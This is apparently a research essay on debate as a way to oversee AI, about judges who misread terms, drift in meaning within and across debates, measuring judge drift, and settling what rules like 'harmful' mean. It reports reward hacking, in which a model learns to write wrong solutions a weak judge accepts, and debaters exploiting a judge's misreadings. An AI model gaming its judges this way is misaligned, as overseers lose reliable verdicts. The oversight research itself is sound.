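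When the judge accepts a plea, the person who asked the question should get both answers, along with the sense in which each is right. If that person needs a single answer, someone who hasn't seen the debate can say which sense the person meant, so neither debater can influence the choice. If the dispute is only partly verbal, the judge should accept the plea only for the disputed word and let the debate continue on the rest. For example, if one camper also thinks the man gave up halfway round the tree, the debaters still have to settle whether he did, and the usual scores of 1 and −1 can apply to that question.

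## What if the judge reads the question differently, or meanings change over time?

If the debaters use a word the same way but the judge uses it differently, neither debater will claim that their dispute is verbal, because between them it isn't. The debate will look normal, but the judge will answer a different question from the one the debaters were arguing about.

Meanings can also change gradually, so a judge who understood the debaters in January may misunderstand them by June. Experiments show that people's standards shift as they work through a series of cases. A fixed AI judge avoids this shift, but debaters adapt to the judge during training, and developers eventually replace it with a newer version that may score the same work differently.

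### When only the judge misunderstands

Suppose old source code compiles with version 2 of the software library, but old binaries fail to start. Alice and Bob both take "backward compatible" to cover only source code, and their only disagreement is about whether the date function still returns 7. Alice correctly says it does. The judge thinks "backward compatible" covers binaries too, but neither debater mentions binaries, because they don't matter on the debaters' reading. The judge therefore sides with Alice and reports that the update is backward compatible. Someone who shares the judge's reading installs the update, and their old programs won't start.

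If the debaters knew how the judge understood the phrase, Bob could win by truthfully pointing out that old binaries fail. He would have no reason to correct the misunderstanding, but Alice would gain by explaining that she and Bob were arguing about source code. In a zero-sum debate, one debater has a motive to expose any misreading that changes who is likely to win.

But Alice will correct the misreading only if she has no better use for the words. Suppose the correction would raise her chance of winning by 4 percentage points, but would take up the words she needs for an argument that would raise it by 6. She will leave the misreading alone, and so will Bob, who benefits from it. Word limits can be tight. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words on critiques, because critics without a limit learned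 to win by writing at length.

Staying silent about what they mean can't raise both debaters' scores in a zero-sum debate, but it can if the developer rewards both of them whenever the judge accepts an answer they agree on. If Alice and Bob both said "yes" and then told the judge that they meant source code only, the judge might reject the answer and neither would be rewarded.

Alice's correction would also be wrong if the person who asked the question cared about binaries. Michael and colleagues told their judges to work out which answer the question's writer had marked as correct. Under that rule, the debaters and judge can't settle what the phrase means by agreeing among themselves.

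It is hard to say how often judges misunderstand a word. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) analyzes 161 wrong verdicts out of 953 by human judges. In 36 of them, the judge misread the debate or missed key evidence, but this category doesn't separate judges who misunderstood a word from those who overlooked a line.

With little extra work, a developer could check whether the judge reads the question differently by giving it the same multiple-choice question as the copies of the debaters. If both debaters' copies say that "backward compatible" covers only source code and the judge says that it covers binaries, the developer can settle the meaning before the verdict. This check only works if somebody thinks to ask about that phrase.

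The UK AI Security Institute's post *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes a protection that works without anyone finding the misunderstood word. It assumes that the judge is wrong about at most a small share of questions, say 2%, but that nobody knows which. Bob, who is trying to refute Alice, may replace the judge's answers with his own on any questions he picks, up to that share. If both debaters had unlimited computing power, Alice could win only with an argument that survives errors in any 2% of the judge's answers. If "backward compatible" appeared in 1% of the questions, Bob could replace the judge's answers to all of them, and Alice would have to make her case without the phrase, almost as if it were banned.

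One difficulty is that trained debaters may ask the judge very unusual questions, so a phrase that is rare in ordinary questions could be common in debates. Another, which a reader of the post pointed out, is that Bob might overrule exactly the few correct answers that Alice needs.

### Drift within a debate

Concept drift is a change over time in what a judge or model takes a word to cover. It could happen within a single debate. Alice might begin by using "backward compatible" to mean that old programs keep working. Bob replies that users can rebuild them, Alice answers in his terms, and a few rounds later both are discussing whether old programs *can be made* to work. Neither has tried to deceive anyone, but the judge is no longer deciding the original question.

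The nearest evidence comes from Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues (2025), in *Stay Focused*. They studied groups of three AI agents that discussed a problem for seven turns and voted on an answer after each turn. These agents were cooperating, with no outside judge to persuade. The researchers said that a discussion had "problem drift" when its answer got worse over successive turns. If $M_r$ is the score of the answer after turn $r$, the change in that turn is

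$$\text{FOCUS}_r = M_r - M_{r-1},$$

and a negative total over several turns counts as drift.

Across ten sets of tasks, between 7% and 89% of discussions drifted. The highest figures came from writing tasks such as summarising and paraphrasing. A program scored those answers by their similarity to a reference text, so a harmless rewording could lower the score. On multiple-choice questions, only 7% to 16% of discussions drifted, but in those the agents abandoned a right answer for a wrong one. Discussions that drifted recovered 9% of the time on translation tasks and 45% of the time on ethical questions.

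This doesn't show that words changed meaning. Eight people examined 170 of the drifting discussions and found a lack of progress in 35% and a "lack of clarity" in 25%, but they used the second label for overanalysis, overgeneralisation and trivial changes. The set-up would make drifting meanings more likely, though, because each agent could see only the previous turn and the answer the group had last voted for. A definition from the first turn would soon disappear unless an agent repeated it.

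*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* describes debates in which each debater had to follow one line of reasoning throughout, based on an assigned general view of the topic. The researchers worried that models trained to be truthful would otherwise exploit ambiguous language and end up saying the same thing in different words. This rule keeps the debaters' positions distinct, but they could still shift together to a new sense of a word.

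If both debaters change what they mean by a term in the same way, neither would use cross-examination to challenge the change, but the judge could question copies of each debater from the opening and from the last round. If both early copies say that an update that breaks old binaries isn't backward compatible, and both late copies say that it is, the meaning of "backward compatible" changed during the debate.

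### Drift from one case to the next

Human judges also change their standards between cases. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. After 200 dots, blue ones became rarer for some participants, who then began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Participants who saw a steady mix did not make this change.

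Warning people that blue dots would become rarer didn't prevent this, and neither did telling them to be consistent or paying them for it. When blue dots became *more* common, the effect reversed and people called fewer of the doubtful ones blue.

The task in the last of the seven studies is closer to what a judge does in a debate. Eighty-four students acted as members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals. The researchers had used other people's ratings to class the proposals as ethical, ambiguous or unethical. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant as a remedy for itching when it would really cause itching. For half of the students, a third of the proposals were unethical throughout. For the rest, the share fell in steps from a third to about 4%, and these students rejected more of the ambiguous proposals at the end than at the start.

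Something similar could happen in successful debate training. As debaters learn to stop telling obvious lies, a judge looking for "misleading" claims may start to count mild exaggerations. The share of claims marked as misleading could then stay the same even as the debaters became more honest.

*Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* reports that when targets are rare, people say "yes" to fewer doubtful cases if they get feedback after each answer, and can say "yes" to more if they don't. *How one block of trials influences the next* reports the same pattern for volunteers judging pictures of skin lesions, but the shift without feedback was too small to rule out chance. The standard that people formed on one batch of pictures also carried over to the next. Judges in real debates will seldom get feedback, since developers use debate where they have no answer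 key. But a judge who has just trained on questions with known answers might become too reluctant to call anything a lie.

An AI judge with no record of earlier debates can't be influenced by them in this way. If a developer retrains the judge on recent cases, the direction of any shift is hard to predict. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, Albrecht and Spektor trained a very small neural network on examples in which one category became rare. The network recognised only 61% of the rare items but all of the common ones, the opposite of the students' behaviour. However, it had learned from correct labels, which makes it more like a person who gets feedback, and it was far simpler than a language model.

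Even an unchanging AI judge can become less reliable when the cases change. *PromptOps* (2026) calls this "judge drift" and defines it as a fixed judge's loss of agreement with the human standard it is meant to apply. For example, a judge might always take "backward compatible" to mean that old source code compiles. That reading could suit the questions until people start asking about phone apps, whose users never see the source code.

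### Learning what a word should cover

Some changes of standard are improvements. Levari and colleagues point out that a shopper who can't find yellow bananas should start to count speckled ones as ripe, but a police officer who sees less violence should not start to count jaywalking as assault. The shopper uses "ripe" to choose among the fruit on sale, whereas "assault" is meant to keep the same meaning however many assaults there are.

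People who grade AI outputs often change their criteria for reasons that are harder to classify. For *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), nine practitioners graded the work of a model that picked out well-known people, companies and other entities from tweets. Five wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of mistakes, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two had required every extracted entity to be a proper noun, but after seeing how often the model failed to do this, they wanted to require it of only *most* entities. The paper calls these changes "criteria drift".

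One participant twice gave an output a bad grade only to be consistent with earlier grades, despite believing the output was fine. Consistency alone is a poor goal because a judge can achieve it by repeating a mistake.

A change is more likely to be learning if the judge can give a reason for it that applies equally to the old cases. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) describes somebody who was setting criteria for scoring medical cases. They already had "Blood Loss" and added "Age" after noticing that losing blood is more dangerous for children. That was just as true of the cases they had already seen, so they should rescore those too. The students on the ethics board had no such reason, because the itching plant was no worse at the end of the session than at the beginning.

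The proper-noun criterion falls in between. Perhaps the two participants realised that a list with one common noun is still useful, or they lowered the standard to what the model could manage. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises this doubt about criteria drift in general and notes that language models also tend to fit their criteria to the outputs they are evaluating. A developer could check whether a change is a reaction to particular outputs by giving two groups of judges different samples of debates. If both groups make the same change, they probably aren't reacting to a few odd examples, although samples from the same model may share its faults.

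### Drift across training

Training changes the debaters even when the judge stays the same. Kenton and colleagues trained a Google model on mathematics problems, with a weaker, unchanging model as the judge. Without debate, the model earned a reward if the judge accepted its solution. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge would accept. In the debate version, a second copy of the model earned a reward for persuading the judge that the solution was wrong.

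With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded it for correct answers directly. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which is the more useful result because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

This is good evidence that an opponent can limit how far a model exploits its judge's mistakes. But it worked because the critic could point to an error. If training teaches both copies to use "backward compatible" as the judge does, the critic has nothing to object to, even though the person who relies on the verdict uses the term differently.

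*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that training pressure concentrates a model's mistakes where reviewers are least likely to catch them. Using a familiar word in a slightly unusual sense seems a likely example of such a mistake.

Continued training doesn't necessarily help. Buhl and colleagues plan to keep training their research assistant by debate after its release, so that its error rate doesn't rise as its work changes. But this trains the assistant to meet the judge's current standard, even if that standard has drifted.

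The judge's standard can also change suddenly when a developer installs a new version of the model. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had older and newer versions of three AI models score the same machine-learning research proposals. The newer Qwen model was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation, although developers often assume that newer judges are stricter. The newer Gemma model seemed slightly stricter, though this could be chance. The newer Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score but wrote a different explanation for each.

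If a developer had used the judge's scores to select the best 30% of proposals, switching from the old version of the judge to the new one would have replaced 37% of the selected proposals for Qwen, 39% for Gemma and 59% for Mistral. Part of this change must be random, because even the same version doesn't always repeat its scores. Giving both versions identical facts about each proposal hardly narrowed the gap, so better information probably doesn't fully explain it. The new versions may have interpreted "sound" or "novel" differently, or given these qualities different weights, but we can't tell which from the scores.

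### Measuring how much the judge has changed

A developer can measure drift in the judge by keeping old transcripts and having it judge them again. Suppose some debaters call an update "backward compatible" when old source code still works but old binaries don't. These debaters win 60% of their debates in January and 72% in June. They might be arguing better, or the judge might be using the phrase more loosely.

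The developer gives January's transcripts to June's judge, who awards this answer 70% of the wins. The arguments are exactly the same as before, so the rise from 60% to 70% comes from the judge:

$$\underbrace{72-60}_{\text{total rise}}=\underbrace{(70-60)}_{\text{judge's standard}}+\underbrace{(72-70)}_{\text{new debates}}.$$

Ten of the 12 points come from the judge's changed standard. The other 2 come from differences between the January and June debates, which could include different questions as well as better arguments. With 400 transcripts from each month, this 2-point difference has a standard error of about 3 points, so it could easily be chance.

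If the judge is an AI model and the developer has kept January's version, the developer should also have January's judge decide June's debates. Suppose this answer wins 66% of them. By this comparison, the debates account for 6 points of the change and the judge for the other 6. The two comparisons can give different results because June's debaters may have learned arguments that work especially well on June's judge. The developer could then reasonably report that the judge accounts for between 6 and 10 points.

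Human judges need more care because reading 400 old transcripts in a row may return them to their old standard, just as people's idea of "blue" depends on the dots they have recently seen. The developer should mix the old transcripts with current ones and use judges who haven't read the old ones.

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, tests a similar method for continuous use. The current judge regularly re-scores a fixed set of examples that people have already rated. These examples stay the same even when new outputs change, so if the judge's scores move away from the human ratings, the judge must have changed. With 200 examples and one re-scored for every five new items, the method detected a switch from one Gemini model to another in all 60 trials on ratings of chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 on ratings of summaries. With 50 examples and one re-scored for every 20 new items, it detected only 7%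 of the switches. Li warns that the human ratings can go out of date if people's standards change.

A win rate can stay the same even when many verdicts change. If June's judge reversed 40 of January's wins and 40 of its losses, the rate would still be 60%, so the developer should also count the reversed verdicts. Reading some of them would help show whether the judge has drifted or learned. If the judge now ignores binaries because nobody uses the old ones any more, the 10-point change may be an improvement.

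Re-judging old transcripts can't detect a change in how the debaters use a term. Suppose that in January, whenever they called an update "backward compatible", either old binaries still worked too or the debaters admitted that they didn't. By June they use the phrase when only old source code still works, and they no longer mention binaries. The old transcripts don't contain this new usage, so its effect would be part of the remaining 2 points, not the 10, and would look like better arguing. To find it, the developer could ask saved copies of the January and June debaters whether an update that breaks only old binaries is backward compatible. If the January copies answer no and the June copies answer yes, the debaters' usage has changed.

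The method also can't detect a misreading that was there from the start. A judge who has always misunderstood the phrase in the same way will give January's transcripts the same verdicts in June, so the developer will measure no drift.

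## What settles the meaning of the criteria that judges apply?

Some verbal disputes still need an answer after everybody has understood them. William James's campers could drop their question once they saw that "go round" had two senses, because nothing depended on the answer. A developer who trains a model to avoid "harmful" answers still has to settle what "harmful" covers, because the model will learn whichever sense the judges reward.

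Developers can narrow the meaning of a word in the criteria with definitions, examples and tests. Detailed rules help a lot, but AI judges given the same rules still often reach different verdicts. To resolve some of these differences, the developer has to choose what the rule should require, and a debate can't make that choice for them.

### When the word matters

As Chalmers notes, contracts and promises can depend on what a word means, just as a murder verdict can. In a Monty Python sketch, a man pays five pounds for an argument and complains that he gets only contradiction. He and the man he paid may differ only over what "argument" means, but they have to settle that to know whether he got what he paid for. "Torture" and "terrorism" also carry a moral judgement. A philosopher can distinguish several senses of "torture", but people may condemn an act much more strongly once their community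 counts it as torture, so what ought to count is a practical question.

The same question arises when a judge's criterion uses the word "harmful". Suppose a user who plans to go three days without food asks an AI model how to do it. The model gives accurate instructions and warns about fainting. Alice and Bob debate whether this answer is harmful. They agree that a few people who get such answers will hurt themselves, and that just as many would have hurt themselves if the model had refused, because they would have found worse advice elsewhere. Alice says the answer isn't harmful, since it leaves people no worse off than a refusal would. Bob says it is, since some people will hurt themselves by following it.

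If the judge bans "harmful" and its synonyms, Alice and Bob have no facts left to disagree about. But if the judge then calls the dispute verbal and ends the debate, the developer still won't know whether to train the model to give answers like this one. Alice and Bob can still debate that question by asking whether the model *should* give the answer. So a judge who suspects that a word in the criterion is causing a verbal dispute should let the debaters keep the word "should", even though it would be a natural word to ban next.

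### Arguing through a word

The philosophers David Plunkett and Tim Sundell gave an influential account of such disputes in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (2013). In what they call a metalinguistic negotiation, each speaker uses a word to argue for how people ought to use it. Suppose two people argue about whether waterboarding is torture. One applies "torture" to any act that causes severe suffering to punish or to get information, while the other applies it only to acts that cause pain as severe as that of organ failure or death. Each may be right in their own sense of the word. Plunkett and Sundell think the two still disagree, because they have conflicting views about which sense to adopt. The choice matters because most people think governments must not do whatever counts as torture.

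Some metalinguistic negotiations are less serious. Sports fans who agree about how fast the racehorse Secretariat ran can still argue about whether he was an athlete. They may really be arguing about whether horses belong on a list of great athletes. In both examples the dispute is verbal but not *merely* verbal, because the parties care about something that depends on the word.

One objection is that people don't think they are arguing about a word. Herman Cappelen argues in *Fixing Language* (2018) that people who disagree about torture care about torture, not about an English word. Plunkett and Sundell accept that speakers may not realise what kind of dispute they are having, but the more firmly speakers deny that it is about a word, the more the account has to explain away.

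The account also competes with a simpler explanation. Perhaps both speakers mean by "torture" whatever their community means by it, as Chalmers's deferring campers did with "go round", and one of them is wrong about what that is. They would then be contradicting each other in the ordinary way, not negotiating over how to use the word. Another worry is that the account makes misusing a word too easy to excuse, since almost anyone who has done so could claim afterwards to have been proposing a better use for it.

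A judge can partly work out what the debaters are arguing about without choosing between these explanations, by looking at the evidence they offer. If Bob cites the criterion's wording or the way people normally use "harmful", he is arguing about what the word means now. If he argues that developers should take responsibility for every injury their models contribute to, he is arguing about what the word ought to mean, and the judge can't settle that with a dictionary.

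### Five ways to fix a criterion

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document that describes how they want their models to behave. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its document, the Model Spec, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm means respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. Alice and Bob could both accept this, because the injuries that follow the answer and those that would follow a refusal are all foreseeable.

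A definition could settle their dispute. Alice wins if the criterion counts an answer as harmful when it makes a serious injury substantially more likely than a refusal would. But the next two debaters may disagree about "serious", and a definition of "serious" may mention "medical treatment", which will also need a definition. This regress would defeat the approach only if every word in every definition caused disagreement. In practice, the developer can stop defining words once judges agree about the cases they meet.

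Detailed definitions can bring AI judges much closer to that point. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), they reduced disagreement between AI models labelling real conversations by a factor of 57 in the best case. The models also followed the definitions more faithfully than human annotators, who tended to substitute their own intuitions. However, models that agree with one another can still misread a definition in the same way, and the humans' intuitions may have been useful evidence that some of the definitions were wrong.

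A developer can check whether a definition needs more work by looking for cases that its possible readings would treat differently. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) measures how ambiguous a rule is by how much a varied group of people would disagree about which concrete actions it allows. It includes a prompt for an AI model to write three short scenarios that comply with one version of a policy but violate another. If nobody can think of a realistic scenario that two readings of "serious" would treat differently, the developer can leave the word as it is.

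Worked cases show how to apply a rule without defining every word in it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) compares the Spec to a written constitution supplemented by case law. In one of the Spec's examples, a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan, and it would violate the Spec if it insisted that the user first justify the business ethically.

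Precedents are difficult to apply because a judge has to decide which new cases resemble the old one. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) describes a request for an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. All five OpenAI models in the study refused. Zhang and colleagues think the tobacco example shows that the models should have complied. But a tobacco business plan needn't contain anything false, whereas this essay would have to argue for a false conclusion, so a judge could reasonably decide that the precedent doesn't apply.

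Easy examples give little guidance on such questions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the examples added to the spec in October have "overdetermined answers" and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. OpenAI had written in March that it prefers examples near an important boundary.

An operational test replaces the judgement with a procedure that anybody can carry out. For example, an answer might count as harmful if at least two of three nurses would advise against sending it. This ends the regress, since the judge only has to count how many nurses object. But the nurses still have to decide what to advise against, and they may use different standards. Training would also teach the model to please nurses, perhaps by adding warnings that they like but that users don't read.

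A developer could instead defer to an authority on what the criterion means, for example by adopting a medical body's published guidance on fasting. This would bring in expertise that neither the judge nor the debaters have. But authorities don't cover everything, and they often define words for their own purposes. The medical body may have written its guidance for doctors, who can examine a patient before giving advice.

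Anthropic says in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026 that it uses words such as "good" and "ethical" in their ordinary sense, with no special definition. This keeps the company from building a narrow definition into the model, but two judges who both defer to ordinary usage can still disagree about what it is. For unclear passages, Anthropic asks Claude to choose the interpretation that makes the document most coherent, given its wording, the reasons and examples it contains, and the company's broader intentions, but two careful readers could also disagree about which interpretation that is.

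Finally, a developer can adjust the criterion based on its effects. If fewer users hurt themselves after the model starts giving careful advice about fasting, that is a good reason to allow the advice. This method comes closest to the purpose of the criterion, but the evidence arrives late, and it is hard to know what the same users would have done after a refusal. The developer also has to decide beforehand which consequences count, such as whether two days of misery without injury is harm, and a survey of users can't settle that by itself.

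### How far AI judges agree about written rules

Zhang and colleagues tested how consistently AI models apply the version of the Model Spec that OpenAI had published by 2025. They generated more than 300,000 requests that set two values against each other, such as doing what the user asks and giving sound business advice. Three models then judged responses from OpenAI's models to a sample of these requests. Each judge read the whole Spec, the request and the response, and rated the response compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous.

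Across 5,000 responses, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% as non-compliant or ambiguous, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 36.5% and o3 flagged 35.5%. Two judges agreed with each other between 67.5% and 76.8% of the time, or about 72% on average. If they had flagged responses at the same rates but at random, they would have agreed about 52% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement, is the share of the possible improvement over chance that they achieved:

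$$\kappa \approx \frac{0.72-0.52}{1-0.52}\approx 0.42.$$

In one case, a parent with a high school education wanted a home science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change but still prepared the children for college, and the model wrote a detailed one. The judge o3 approved it because it contained nothing false. Another judge, Claude 4 Sonnet, objected that leaving out two well-established theories was incompatible with factual accuracy. Both judges had read the curriculum correctly, but they disagreed over whether a response can fail to be "factual" by omission. The answer determines how a model trained on their verdicts would respond to similar requests.

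Claude wasn't always the stricter judge. Another user asked for a bank's method of assessing loan applicants, and the model replied that it had no access to real methods and gave a simplified, made-up example. Claude approved this response, but o3 classed it as financial advice and faulted it for having no disclaimer. Zhang and colleagues report that most of the disagreements they checked came from different interpretations of the Spec, not from oversights.

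Some of the disagreement is probably random. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), AI judges scored the same response ten times, and at least one rating in five differed from the judge's most frequent score. Those judges gave overall scores without a written specification, so the figure may not apply here, but a developer should ask each judge several times before concluding that two judges read a rule differently. The disagreement also arose on unusually hard requests, which the researchers designed to create conflicts. Judges would presumably agree more often about ordinary requests, and newer models may agree more often about the hard ones.

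The responses can reveal faults in the rules. When OpenAI's five models responded to a request in very different ways, a majority of the judges still flagged all five responses in 9.7% of cases. When the models responded similarly, this happened in only 0.7% of cases. If five very different responses all break the rules, perhaps no response could satisfy them. In some of these cases, a refusal would conflict with the instruction to assume good intentions, and a full answer would conflict with a safety rule. Better definitions won't help in those cases, because the developer has to decide which rule should take priority.

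Without an answer key, a developer can at least check whether a judge contradicts itself. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) points out that the Model Spec has no "ground truth" and proposes a test that doesn't need one. Score a judge's verdict on each rule as 1 if the response complies, 0 if it violates the rule and ½ if the judge is unsure. Its verdict on the whole set of $n$ rules should then be

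$$v_{\text{all}}=\min(v_1,\dots,v_n).$$

A judge who says that a response violates a set of rules, but finds that it violates no single rule in the set, has made a mistake, whatever the rules mean. But a judge who consistently used either Bob's or Alice's sense of "harmful" would avoid this mistake.

### When more than one rating is right

Developers usually check an AI judge by comparing its ratings with human ones. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows that this check can go wrong when raters have to choose one rating for an answer that has more than one reasonable rating.

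For example, suppose human raters have to say whether an answer is helpful. Thirty per cent think that only "yes" is reasonable, 20% think that only "no" is, and the other 50% think that either would do. If people in this last group say "no" four times out of five, then leaving aside careless mistakes,

$$\begin{pmatrix}\text{yes}\\ \text{no}\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0.2\\0&1&0.8\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.3\\0.2\\0.5\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.4\\0.6\end{pmatrix}.$$

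The majority answer is "no", even though 80% of the raters consider "yes" reasonable and only 70% consider "no" reasonable.

Suppose an AI judge has exactly the same mix of views as the humans but answers "yes" whenever both ratings are reasonable. It will answer "yes" 80% of the time and appear to disagree with the humans. Another AI judge never treats both ratings as reasonable and answers "yes" 40% of the time. It will match the human ratings perfectly, so a developer who compares only these ratings will wrongly choose it, even though it interprets the question differently from the humans.

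Guerdan and colleagues recommend asking raters to mark every rating they consider reasonable. In the later version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, which covers 11 real rating tasks and nine commercial AI models, judges chosen using single ratings performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen by the recommended method. Another option is to add "maybe" to the possible answers and tell raters to use it whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable. A "verbal" verdict would do something similar for a debate.

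*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) explains why careful definitions can't remove every such case. A word is ambiguous if it has several meanings, and vague if its meaning is clear but its boundary isn't. A definition can choose between Alice's and Bob's senses of "harmful", but some injuries will still be borderline cases of "serious". If the developer makes an AI judge answer yes or no in these cases, the judge's own values determine the verdict, even though it seems to follow from the rules. The developer also loses a chance to notice that the rules need work.

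### Text, guidelines or judge?

A judge who marks both ratings as reasonable hasn't explained why. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (Jayaweera and Dorr, 2025) reviews three sources of disagreement among people who label data: the text, the guidelines and the annotators. Its examples come from a task in which annotators read two sentences and say whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.

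In one example, an organisation hopes to take on 25 or 35 more people when a new building opens. Annotators disagree about whether this implies that a waiting list already exists, and Jayaweera and Dorr attribute the disagreement to the text. In another example, somebody is halfway to the subway when they decide to walk to work. The second sentence says they decide to walk "instead of take the subway", and annotators disagree about whether the decision comes before the journey or during it. This disagreement comes from the guidelines, which don't specify which time to consider.

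In the third example, annotators judge whether one sentence follows from another. The first describes sunlight turning auburn hair gold, and in the second the hair turns gold before the sunlight reaches it. Some annotators may accept that the second follows from the first just because the two share so many words. Other differences between annotators are more defensible, such as whether they accept a small, plausible addition to what a text states.

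Jayaweera and Dorr think ambiguity in the text deserves the most attention, because clearer instructions can usually fix the guidelines and some differences between annotators are simply errors. But the three sources of disagreement are hard to separate, and they acknowledge that nobody has an established method for doing so. For example, the disagreement about the waiting list could equally be a fault in the guidelines, since an instruction to count only what the first sentence states would settle it.

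A developer could make some progress by changing one thing at a time. Suppose two judges disagree about whether the advice on fasting is harmful. The developer first asks each judge the same question again to see whether their verdicts are stable. Next, the developer rewrites any unclear sentence in the advice but keeps the criterion the same. Then the developer restores the original advice and clarifies the criterion. If the judges agree only after the last change, the criterion was probably the problem. If their verdicts are stable and they still disagree after each change, they probably have different background beliefs or values.

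Agreement needs checking too. Jayaweera and Dorr mention that annotators sometimes choose the same label for different reasons. This is another form of verbal agreement. Two judges might both call the advice harmless, one because the user would find worse advice elsewhere and the other because she thinks three days without food is safe. A developer who reads only their verdicts would not know which reason the model was learning from.

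### Where to send each dispute

Different people are in a position to settle different parts of a dispute. A debate can help a judge with the facts, but Alice has no more authority than Bob to decide what OpenAI or Anthropic should mean by "harmful". A judge could sort a dispute in the following way:

1. Ask the debaters what they still disagree about without the disputed word. If they disagree about a fact, let them debate it.
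2. If a difference over the word remains, check whether the verdict depends on it. If it doesn't, report what is true in each sense.
3. If the verdict does depend on the word, look for a definition, worked case or earlier ruling that covers the dispute. If there is one, apply it and name it in the verdict.
4. If nothing covers the dispute, or the sources conflict, ask whoever has authority over the criterion to decide. Leave the debate out of training until they answer.
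5. Record their ruling and the reason for it, so that later judges can use it as a precedent.

If a debater argues in the third step that the existing definition is bad, the judge should still apply it and pass the argument on. Otherwise a debater could win by persuading the judge to change the rules. Similarly, in a passage of the revised Model Spec that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", including when the instructions are OpenAI's own. A judge who quietly improved the definition of "harmful" would be doing what OpenAI warns against.

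Suppose Alice and Bob had also disagreed about whether users would find worse advice after a refusal. They could debate that question of fact with evidence. Once they agree, the judge still has to know whether to compare the answer with a refusal. OpenAI's description of harm minimisation doesn't settle this, so unless a worked case does, the judge should ask the company, "Does an injury count if the user would probably have suffered it anyway?", without saying which debater each reply would favour.

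Who has the authority to settle a word's meaning depends on where the word comes from. OpenAI writes the Spec and sets its boundaries, but most of its rules are defaults that developers and users can change (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). If a user asks for a "short" summary and the debaters disagree about whether 300 words is short, the judge should ask the user. Questions about a rule that users can't override have to go to OpenAI. OpenAI lets any employee propose changes to the Spec, and people from several departments approve the final version.

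Someone with the authority to decide what a criterion means can still decide badly. For example, a company that sells access to a model has a commercial reason to prefer a narrow definition of harm. Publishing each ruling with its reason would help outsiders notice when this commercial interest has influenced a ruling, and object. OpenAI already asks the public where they disagree with the balance it has struck, but it still makes the final decision.

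The people with authority can't rule on every disagreement individually. Zhang and colleagues' agreement rates imply that at least one of the three judges dissented on about 2,080 of the 5,000 responses. But many of these disagreements probably raise the same few questions, such as whether leaving something out can make a response inaccurate. The developer should therefore group the disputes by question and ask for a ruling on each question. After each ruling, the developer should also rejudge the earlier debates in that group, because some of their verdicts will have relied on the reading that the ruling rejects.
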